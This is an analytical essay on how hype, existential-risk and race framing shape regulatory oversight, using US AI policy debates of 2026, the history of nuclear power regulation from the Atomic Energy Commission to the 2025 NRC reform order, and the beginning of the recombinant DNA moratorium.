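# How Hype and Existential-Risk Framing Affect Regulatory Scrutiny of Emerging Technologies

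## What framing and scrutiny mean, and how one might change the other

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features seem important and others do not. People usually frame a new technology before anyone can measure what it does, and legislators have to decide how closely to oversee it while those first descriptions are most of what they know. In September 2026, the United States Congress heard two very different descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI) within about a week. A researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic and another who still worked there warned that AI could kill everyone, and members of both parties called for new rules. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quoted Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat: "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned instead that if Congress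 imposed a moratorium on AI development, "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

Kelly and Johnson were talking about the same industry in the same month, but one worried about what the machines might do and the other about who would build them first. People have argued since long before AI about whether such descriptions change the oversight that follows, and in which direction. They often mean different things by "hype", "alarm" and "oversight".

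### Hype, existential risk and the race

Hype consists of claims about a technology's future benefits or powers that go beyond the evidence available when people make them. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which advertised that its future systems could have "power beyond any technology yet created". A claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later, because the label describes only the state of the evidence at the time.

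Existential-risk framing presents a technology as a possible cause of human extinction or a comparable irreversible catastrophe. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Race framing presents a technology as a contest, usually between nations, in which the main danger is falling behind. Johnson's remark about China is a short example of race framing.

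These frames overlap more than their users' disputes suggest. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that doomsday scenarios capture media attention the way hype does. The two are also logically connected, since warning that a machine may overpower humanity means crediting it with enormous power. One speaker can use all three frames. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and his company made the promise about unprecedented power. In a July 2024 Washington Post opinion article, he described the future of AI as a contest between a democratic version and an authoritarian one. Because sorting people into boosters and doomsayers would misclassify some of the most influential, it is better to compare particular statements made to particular audiences at particular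 times.

A frame can be true, since a speaker who puts one true statement ahead of another is also framing.

### Five questions about depth

Depth of scrutiny is how thoroughly public bodies oversee a technology. Five questions give the idea some content.

- **Whom do the overseers hear?** A committee that listens only to company heads will learn about a different set of dangers from one that also listens to workers, people who live near a plant, and scientists with no stake in the outcome.
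- **What must developers disclose?** A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models; laws mark the category off by thresholds of computing power, spending or revenue.
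- **What can the overseer stop or correct?** Powers run from a letter requesting an explanation to an order that closes a factory. Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI model.
- **Is the overseer independent of the technology's promoters?** The worry here is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. An agency with a legal duty to promote a technology and to police it has this problem from its first day, whatever its staff are like.
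- **How much time does the scrutiny take?** This covers both the deliberation before a rule and the attention that continues after it. More time is a sign of depth only if somebody uses it to gather evidence. Ten years in which no one decides anything is not thorough oversight.

The answers can vary independently, and there is no sensible way to combine them into a single score. A law can require extensive disclosure without giving anyone the power to act on what companies disclose. Deep scrutiny is also not always good, because an overseer can be thorough about the wrong danger or impose a burden that the danger does not warrant.

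Researchers often count hearings instead, because hearings are public and easy to count. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) explains why this misleads. It opens with a congressional investigation into a secret Facebook group in which US border agents joked about the deaths of migrants. The House committee fought the administration for records, went through posts and emails, and published its findings more than two years later. It never held a hearing, so a count of hearings would miss the investigation. Hearing counts can also overstate scrutiny. A former staff member told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics". Selin and Moore also compared hearings with two less visible methods, staff reviews and evaluations by Congress's audit agency, for two committees between 1999 and 2021, and found that the three showed different patterns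 over time.

Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. But counting hearings is a flawed way to measure scrutiny, because it gives a hearing that forces the release of documents the same weight as one where legislators flatter the witness.

Bills are an even worse unit of measurement, because most never become law and a single bill can both add and remove oversight. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would add a federal duty to disclose, but it would also preempt (displace) state laws on AI development for three years. Someone counting bills would record it as one more effort at regulation, but whether it deepened oversight would depend on how much the states were doing before.

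### Theories that connect description to oversight

Securitisation means treating an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary debate seems dispensable. In the best-known version of the theory, set out by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde in *Security* (1998), an actor presents something as an existential threat to a "referent object", the thing in need of protection, and thereby wins support for measures that the usual rules would forbid. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, compares saying "security" to making a promise or placing a bet, because saying the word performs the act. An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary, and Wæver warns that power holders can always try this to gain control of an issue. Buzan and his co-authors hold that the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim,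 but *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the later literature, reports that the theory's founders left acceptance vague. The review separates moral support from a formal mandate, citing Tony Blair, who in 2003 obtained Parliament's agreement to invade Iraq without winning over the public. Warnings about extinction and warnings about China both fit the theory, but they have different referent objects. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitisation to advanced AI, lists the nation among the possible ones. If the technology endangers humanity, the exceptional measure is to restrain its developers, whereas if a rival endangers the nation, it may be to loosen the restraints on them.

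In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) divided public attention to a problem into five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry, often while conditions are at their worst. A dramatic event then brings public alarm and euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem. People begin to see what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue settles into a final stage in which the agencies and programmes created at the peak tend to outlive the concern that produced them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) later tested the model and found that government organisational activity peaks either with public concern or immediately after it, so the window for creating new oversight is short. Measuring oversight at the height of the alarm will probably overstate it. A measurement some years later is more telling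 because it shows which powers survived.

A policy venue is a body with authority over an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that an issue's public image and its venue influence each other, and that people who lose in one venue try to redescribe the issue so that a friendlier one can claim it. O'Shaughnessy applies a version of this to AI, arguing that urgent talk of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities across nearly all domains, turns AI into a national security matter and moves it towards forums such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil society groups have no place. Trahan apparently had the same possibility in mind when she defended her bill by saying it would put AI safety in the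 Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Moving an issue to a new venue can also meet resistance from existing ones. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that a proposal for a select committee on AI annoyed some members of Congress because it might clash with the jurisdiction of existing committees.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by examining a sample of what the agency does. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups notice violations and complain, and they step in when somebody does. The paper argues that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time and effort, and that scholars had mistaken this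 preference for neglect. The distinction also applies to the oversight of companies, where inspections and tests before release are patrols, and incident reports, whistleblower protections and the right to sue are fire alarms. Fire alarms work only when somebody can see a harm and survive to report it, as with biased hiring software or a leaking pipe. They do not suit a danger whose first clear instance would be the catastrophe itself, so anyone who takes existential-risk framing seriously has a reason to ask for patrols.

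The sociology of expectations studies what promises do before they are kept. Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and other scholars observed that a widely shared promise about a technology works as a claim on resources, so funders pay, firms join in for fear of missing out, and governments give the developers a protected space in which to deliver. On this account, hype can bring protection from regulation as well as money, because a rule that might slow the technology looks like an attack on its promised benefits. Alarm can work in a similar way. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the promise of transformative benefits secures the authority and resources to build AI systems, while the prospect of catastrophe justifies faster investment in safer ones. Both promises and warnings would then benefit the same companies. This argument about incentives does not show that the people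 who give the warnings are insincere.

### Five predictions, and what would count against them

Many people who warn of catastrophe expect their warnings to deepen oversight. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the danger creates an international legal obligation to regulate AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, plausibly argues that narratives of existential risk mobilise political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. But it also observes that the three powers have come to talk about AI threats in similar ways and still govern AI differently, which is a reason to doubt that framing alone determines scrutiny. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes that regulatory action has been slow to develop. If loud and lasting alarm left disclosure duties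 and stopping powers unchanged, that would count against the prediction that warnings deepen oversight. So would evidence that the alarm made people less willing to listen to those raising it. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

A second camp expects alarm to narrow oversight to remote dangers, or to hand it to industry. On the narrowing claim, critics reviewed by Bareis and colleagues argue that the debate about uncontrollable AI absorbs intellectual, regulatory and material resources that could go to present problems, such as the monopoly power of large technology companies or the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. Experiments and counts of documents can directly test for this crowding out, in which attention to one danger reduces attention to others. The handover claim is that if lawmakers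 accept AI as wholly unprecedented, they will set aside the ordinary law of product safety and corporate responsibility and defer to the few people who claim to understand AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* calls this attitude "AI exceptionalism". Either claim could be true without the other. If legislators dealt with privacy, bias and jobs at the same rate after the alarm as before, that would be evidence against the narrowing claim. Rules that gave real powers to bodies the companies neither staff nor fund would be evidence against the handover claim.

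Security scholars have had a related argument about speed. Claudia Aradau holds that securitisation necessarily brings fast-track decisions and the creation of enemies. Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, replies that this treats one version of the logic of security as its essence. A legislature that believed in a mortal danger and still deliberated slowly, in public, with a wide range of witnesses, would be evidence for Roe's argument.

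Other critics of alarm fear that it will lead to too much regulation rather than too little. O'Shaughnessy, who shares both fears, points to proposals that would require companies to obtain a government licence before training an advanced AI system. Large firms could bear the burden, but small businesses and open-source projects would struggle to compete, and the danger seemed speculative to O'Shaughnessy in 2023. Johnson expressed a similar concern when he said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). The prediction that alarm leads to excessive regulation is hard to test fairly because it is easy to call a rule excessive in hindsight. A fair test would consider both the burden a rule imposed and what its makers could have known when they wrote it. The prediction would fail where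 alarm produced drastic proposals but laws that imposed little burden, or where a regulator began with strict rules and relaxed them promptly as reassuring evidence came in.

Critics of race framing expect it to loosen oversight. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric, as well as an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. Johnson's remarks of September 2026 fit this warning, since he moved from the edge over China to the conclusion that companies "can self-regulate". But in the same exchange with reporters he said, "I think you need independent auditors," and asked developers for transparency. The critics' prediction would be wrong if lawmakers who invoke a foreign rival regularly vote for audits, disclosure and powers to stop a product. It applies only to a country's oversight of its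 own developers, because fear of a rival can produce strict controls of another sort, such as the American restrictions on China's access to advanced semiconductors.

People who sincerely use the race frame say that regulators tend to ignore the real harm that delay can do. Johnson says losing the lead has "serious national security implications for every American family". This can be true even if the critics are right that race framing loosens oversight, because keeping the lead might justify looser oversight. The claim is partly a value judgement, which no case can refute, but it also depends on three factual assumptions that evidence can test. These are that the rules in question would slow developers appreciably, that the rival would not be slowing down for its own reasons, and that a lead of the length at stake would matter. The argument would be weak against a safety rule that required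 only a few days of paperwork.

### The choice of cases

We can test these predictions against three older technologies and five episodes in AI policy. Nuclear power, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) and nanotechnology all attracted great promises and great fears, and each has decades of history, long enough to see what oversight remained after the excitement passed. The AI episodes are the US Senate hearings and executive order that began in 2023, the European Union's AI Act, the state laws on catastrophic risk, the attempt to block state AI laws, and activity in Congress in the autumn of 2026. They differ in venue and in which frame was dominant, and several involve competing frames within the same dispute.

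All eight cases attracted strong framing, which biases the selection in a way that careful reading cannot correct. It leaves out the many technologies that never did, such as the shipping container, which changed the world's ports without anyone presenting it to legislators as a salvation or an existential threat. Without such cases, there is no way to tell how much scrutiny a technology gets in the absence of strong framing, and all five predictions assume that baseline. The cases do allow comparison over time, to see whether a technology's oversight changed after its framing did.

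Even then, the order of events can be misleading. A technology's danger may cause both alarm and regulation, without the alarm affecting the regulation. An accident can change both the description of a technology and the law within the same month. The AI episodes are also not independent, because many of the same companies, advocates and legislators appear in several of them, and people in one episode had watched the last. Five such episodes therefore provide less evidence than five independent trials would. The evidence is best where a record shows a lawmaker or an official giving a particular description as the reason for a particular power, or for its absence, while someone else present was offering a different one.

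## Nuclear power in the United States, from 1946 to the present

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water into steam that drives a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, so if the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and may release radioactive material over the surrounding area. Engineers knew this before any American company had built a plant. But Congress had first dealt with nuclear energy as a weapon, and for three decades it oversaw reactors through institutions designed to control the bomb.

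### One commission and one committee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian commissioners, to take over the wartime bomb programme. The Act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later inherited the AEC's regulatory work, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly of the technology". The Act barred companies from owning reactors and treated most information about reactors as secret from the moment anyone produced it.

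Congress oversaw the AEC through a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. Nearly every bill on atomic energy went to it, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, which only study issues, it could write legislation. It also gained some control over funding. According to Power Magazine, the Senate in 1951 gave three of the Joint Committee's members seats on the appropriations committee for all atomic matters. The House never agreed to do the same.

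In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The AEC now had three jobs: building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The officials who reviewed reactor safety worked for commissioners who wanted reactors built. The agency gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, according to a second history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

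In 1946 US nuclear policy was a near-textbook case of securitisation, with secrecy and monopoly as the exceptional measures. By 1954 nuclear technology was presented as a source of cheap electricity as well as a military threat. That year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy power "too cheap to meter". Historians still argue about whether he meant the reactors then being designed or nuclear fusion, which nobody has yet turned into a power station, but the public took his words as a promise about reactors. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book on agendas, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) describe Americans in 1955 as convinced of that promise.

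International rivalry made the promise of nuclear power more urgent. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won the race for nuclear power. The Soviets connected a small reactor to their grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall in 1956. That summer the Senate passed a bill for the government to build reactors itself, but the House rejected it.

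The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, recalls that conservative utility managers held back from building reactors until Congress threatened to set up competing government plants. So the hype came largely from the government, which had a foreign policy reason to want reactors soon. This made independent oversight less likely, since the government would have had to appoint a critic of its own project.

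### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. It was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, cooled by liquid sodium. The United States had little experience with such reactors, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier.

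The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed such plans for the AEC. In June the panel reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public, and it recommended more experiments.

The AEC did not publish the report. Murray told members of Congress about it at a budget hearing, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked for a copy. The AEC offered one if the committee would keep it confidential, and Anderson refused. In August the commissioners granted the permit over Murray's dissent. They reasoned that the company could resolve the open questions during construction and that the AEC would check again before letting the reactor operate.

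Anderson complained publicly, and three labour unions, including the United Automobile Workers, challenged the permit. The AEC upheld its decision after a hearing. A federal appeals court overturned it in 1960, but in June 1961 the Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the law required a definite finding of safety only before operation. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called this "a light-hearted approach" to a terribly dangerous process. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

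The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but the accident did not contaminate the surrounding area.

The advisers had accurately described the danger in writing two months before the decision, but their description reached only people who also wanted the reactor. The race with the Soviet Union and Britain may have influenced the decision, and the timing fits, but this is an inference because the commissioners justified the permit on technical grounds. The effect of secrecy is clearer, because without Murray's indiscretion Anderson might not have known there was a report to ask for.

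### A catastrophe study and a limit on liability

Manufacturers feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor. The Joint Committee asked the AEC for a study of how that compared with the damage an accident could cause. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the study, usually known by its document number, WASH-740, in March 1957.

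The Brookhaven group considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a large city, that had run long enough to build up a full load of radioactive products. In the worst case, half of those products escaped into the air in unfavorable weather. The group estimated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. It had no good way to calculate how likely this was. The experts it consulted knew so little about the odds that their guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

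In September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The government would pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and nobody would be liable for damage beyond the combined $560 million. That limit was 8% of the worst-case damage in the study. Any further compensation would depend on a later Congress voting more money.

An official estimate of catastrophe, the nearest thing in the 1950s to existential-risk framing of a power station, led Congress to shield the industry from liability. Legislators had already decided to have reactors, so they treated a warning that thousands could die as an insurance problem rather than a reason for restraint, the response usually expected. The same Act also gave the AEC's safety advisers permanent legal standing, required the AEC to publish their reports, and required a public hearing on each application. These provisions were Anderson's answer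 to the Fermi affair. They were the decade's largest gain in disclosure, which is easy to miss if the law is judged by its liability clause alone.

In 1964 and 1965, Brookhaven National Laboratory updated its estimate of deaths from a severe reactor accident to account for the larger reactors that utilities were then ordering. The estimate rose to as many as 45,000. The Atomic Energy Commission, still reluctant to be open, left the new work unpublished until 1973.

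### How the monopoly broke

Baumgartner and Jones made the nuclear industry their leading example of what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small group controls both the institutions that make policy and how other people understand the subject. They made the case in a 1991 article, "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems", and expanded it in their 1993 book.

Baumgartner and Jones measured press coverage with the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines. They sorted the titles of articles on civilian nuclear power into positive, negative and neutral, according to whether someone in the industry would have been pleased to see the title. For Congress, they used the published index of hearings to track how many there were, which committees held them, and whether the subject was favourable or critical. Their proposal also lists newspaper indexes, share prices,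 regulatory data and figures on the underlying problem, so that they could compare the timing of changes in different places.

The political scientist Paul Cairney summarises the results in a textbook chapter, *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011). After the war, enthusiasm brought nuclear power to the government's attention and helped supporters build the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Attention then fell, and experts, agencies and companies took over the details. From the late 1960s, scientists inside the field began to voice doubts about safety, and local groups and environmentalists took those doubts into licensing hearings. During the 1970s, negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. More congressional committees took an interest and their hearings grew more critical, and courts and state governments followed.

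According to Cairney, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cemented an image of nuclear power that had already changed, whereas the popular account holds that the accident turned the country against it. He also finds that enthusiasm for nuclear power had lasting effects, because people took about twenty years to appreciate the costs, and by then the programme was too far advanced to reverse easily.

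*The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) found that particular committees had a consistent slant. If that is right, much of the change in Congress's tone may have come from new committees joining in, while few members of the old one changed their minds. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) explains how new committees get involved. Strict rules decide which committee receives a bill, but chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings that don't involve a bill, and can use them to claim new issues. Senator Edmund Muskie did something like this in 1968, when a subcommittee on air and water pollution examined the hot water that power stations discharged into rivers.

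These studies are good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about cause. Magazine titles are a crude measure of what people believed. Utilities also ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, so many more Americans suddenly had a proposed plant nearby. Some of the opposition would probably have appeared regardless of how people described the technology.

The opponents' arguments in these years were also less apocalyptic than one might expect. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account of the licensing fights, reports that citizen groups could not find a respectable technical basis for their fear that plants might "blow up", so they had to argue about more mundane dangers, such as the cancer and genetic risks of the small amounts of radioactivity that reactors release in normal operation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two experts at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, had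 been pressing that point since 1969. In 1971 the AEC retreated and proposed stricter limits on releases.

The decisive court case also arose from a mundane concern. Residents near Chesapeake Bay objected to a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, largely because its warm water might harm the bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, which had just come into force, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC's rules let its licensing boards ignore those effects unless somebody raised them. In July 1971 Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this made "a mockery of the Act" and that the AEC must weigh the effects itself for every plant.

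The AEC chose not to appeal, and licensing nearly stopped while it rewrote its procedures. The Joint Committee had decided for twenty-five years which laws applied to reactors, but a general environmental statute had bypassed it. James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman that summer, told the industry to expect the agency to act as a referee and no longer as its champion.

Outsiders began to make arguments about catastrophe once they had a forum for them. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, drew attention to small-scale tests in which emergency cooling water had failed to reach a model reactor core. The AEC then held hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 into 1973, at which some of its own researchers testified to their doubts.

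### The split, and the end of the Joint Committee

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate research agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over promotion. Congress acted partly out of concern about safety, but the oil crisis of 1973 had also persuaded it and the White House that the country needed one agency for all kinds of energy research, and the AEC was an obstacle to that. According to a history quoted by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reformers first had "to disarm" the Joint Committee, which had long obstructed any reorganisation that might slow atomic development. The committee lost its power over legislation in January 1977 and closed that August, and several ordinary committees divided up its work.

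States gained influence over nuclear power through economic regulation. Courts had ruled that federal law preempted state rules on radiation safety, so California defended its 1976 law, which barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of the waste, as economic policy. The state argued that a plant with nowhere to put its waste might become a very expensive burden. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 1983 and upheld the law, which gave California a say over the waste problem because the state had framed it as an economic risk instead of a safety risk.

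### Overdue scrutiny, or costly overreaction?

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

People who think fear produced overdue scrutiny can point out that the experts needed it. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study pioneered methods for calculating how likely different accidents were. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, note that the study ranked the type of accident that later occurred at Three Mile Island among the most probable. But critics found serious gaps in the study, and the NRC moved away from it shortly before the accident. If anything, the scrutiny of the 1970s was too shallow in important areas, since the industry learned to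 train operators properly, study minor failures and take human error seriously only after the accident.

The opposing case is that frightened politicians and officials added rules whose cost bore no relation to the danger. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* (Lichter, 1983) describes how oversight tightened as public opinion soured. Regulators grew suspicious, and hearings became more frequent and harsher. Builders had to replace finished work when requirements changed. Cohen argues that the safety research of the period proved nuclear power "vastly superior" for the environment to burning fossil fuels, which he considers the only real alternative. On that view, each cancelled reactor meant more coal smoke, which kills people every year even without an accident.

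Both arguments have some merit, and the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, came close to saying so. It found the NRC unfit for its task, but it also warned that voluminous and complex regulations could themselves harm safety. Operators busy complying with thousands of pages of rules may miss a fault like the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

Neither side can attribute the industry's decline to regulation alone. Utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after 1973, and high interest rates made projects that took ten years to build more expensive. A paper from the French institute Ifri concludes that economics, more than politics, largely explains the industry's difficulties. The comparison with France partly supports critics of American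 regulation. By 2001 France had cancelled only two plants in its history and got more than three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, while the American share had never passed a fifth. But France had one state utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, so it differed from the United States in much more than its level of fear.

### The race returns

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It required the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on any application to keep an existing one running. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue the final versions by November 2026. The order directed the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had objected to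 the Fermi permit, to the minimum staff and work the law allows.

The order also returned to Gofman and Tamplin's argument about small doses, but took the opposite side. American radiation rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The principle of keeping exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" follows from this model. The order called both unscientific and asked the NRC to reconsider them in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy.

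Two companion orders gave the reason for haste. One cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and set a goal of having ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. The other directed the Energy Department to treat AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities. The reasoning was similar to that of officials in 1956, though the rival was now China (see the section on blocking state AI laws).

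Guerra and Khlaaf think the AI race is a pretext for discarding safety standards. They object that the deadline applies even to designs with no safety record, and that the order offers no scientific replacement for the radiation model, which the main international bodies still endorse. They worry most about the NRC's independence. An order of February 2025 had already put the rule-making of independent agencies under White House review. Under a separate pilot programme, the Energy Department can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence and promises their designs a fast track to one later. Under an agreement of October 2025, the NRC will then concentrate on new risks, such as those from design changes. Meanwhile, AI companies are investing directly in the firms that would supply their power. The AI Now Institute's later *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* recommends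 that federal policymakers undo the White House's control.

Supporters of the order reply that the old system also caused deaths, though less visible ones. The order says that the NRC guarded against the remotest risks while ignoring the consequences of doing so, and notes that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial service. Members of both parties were impatient with the NRC, and not only because of AI. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which directed the agency to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Critics of the linear model of radiation risk say that evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is weak and that cells can repair some damage. Guerra and Khlaaf acknowledge that scientists disagree about low doses, but point out that some studies put the risk higher than the official model does.

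The deadline itself may be the least troubling part. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, which is sodium-cooled like Fermi, about 18 months after accepting the application. Fast reviews are evidently possible, at least for a construction permit. Much depends on what the NRC does when time runs out and the evidence is incomplete. The deadline would push applicants to prepare properly if the NRC rejected such applications, but approving them and leaving the doubts for later would repeat the bargain Douglas objected to in 1961.

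The AI argument for reform is weaker than the general one. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 extra gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one, and developing a plant often takes ten to twenty years. Upgrades to existing plants could help sooner, but a new reactor licensed in 2026 would do very little for a race that its advocates expect to be decided within a few years.

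In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, without giving a cause. This may be the change with the most lasting effect. Congress had given commissioners fixed terms so that they could refuse a licence without fearing for their jobs. The NRC still has the legal power to refuse one, as the AEC had in 1956.

| | 1957 | 1977 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom do the overseers hear?** | Mainly the industry, the AEC's experts and the Joint Committee; unions had just forced a hearing on Fermi | Residents, environmental groups and dissenting scientists, before the NRC, courts, states and several committees | Outsiders can still intervene in NRC licensing; the Defense and Energy Departments have gained a voice on radiation limits |
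| **What must developers and regulators disclose?** | Safety advisers' reports, from September; much technical work stayed secret | Safety reviews and environmental impact statements for each plant | Much the same for NRC licences; pilot reactors bypass that process |
| **What can the overseer stop or correct?** | The AEC could refuse a permit or licence, but was reluctant to | The NRC could refuse or shut down a plant; courts could send decisions back; states could block plants on economic grounds | The NRC keeps its powers, but the Energy Department decides on pilot reactors |
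| **Is it independent of promoters?** | No; the AEC did both jobs | Largely, after the split of 1974 | Less so, with White House review of rules and a commissioner dismissed |
| **How much time does it take?** | About seven months for the Fermi permit, then years of litigation | Often several years | At most 18 months for a new reactor, under the 2025 order |

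## Recombinant DNA, from the 1974 moratorium to the 1986 federal framework

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they divide and can sometimes use it to make a useful protein such as insulin.

The scientists doing recombinant DNA experiments raised the alarm themselves, before anything had gone wrong, whereas the American government had promoted nuclear power and kept some of its dangers quiet. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He might then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and later described the situation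 as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, so he knew it well but was hardly neutral.

Berg put that step off. By 1973 two other Californian scientists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had found a much easier way to splice genes. At a conference that summer, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The researchers there asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

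### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile experiments.

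The signers warned of new infections and cancers, not extinction, and they specified which experiments worried them and when the pause should end. Many colleagues grumbled, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the pause.

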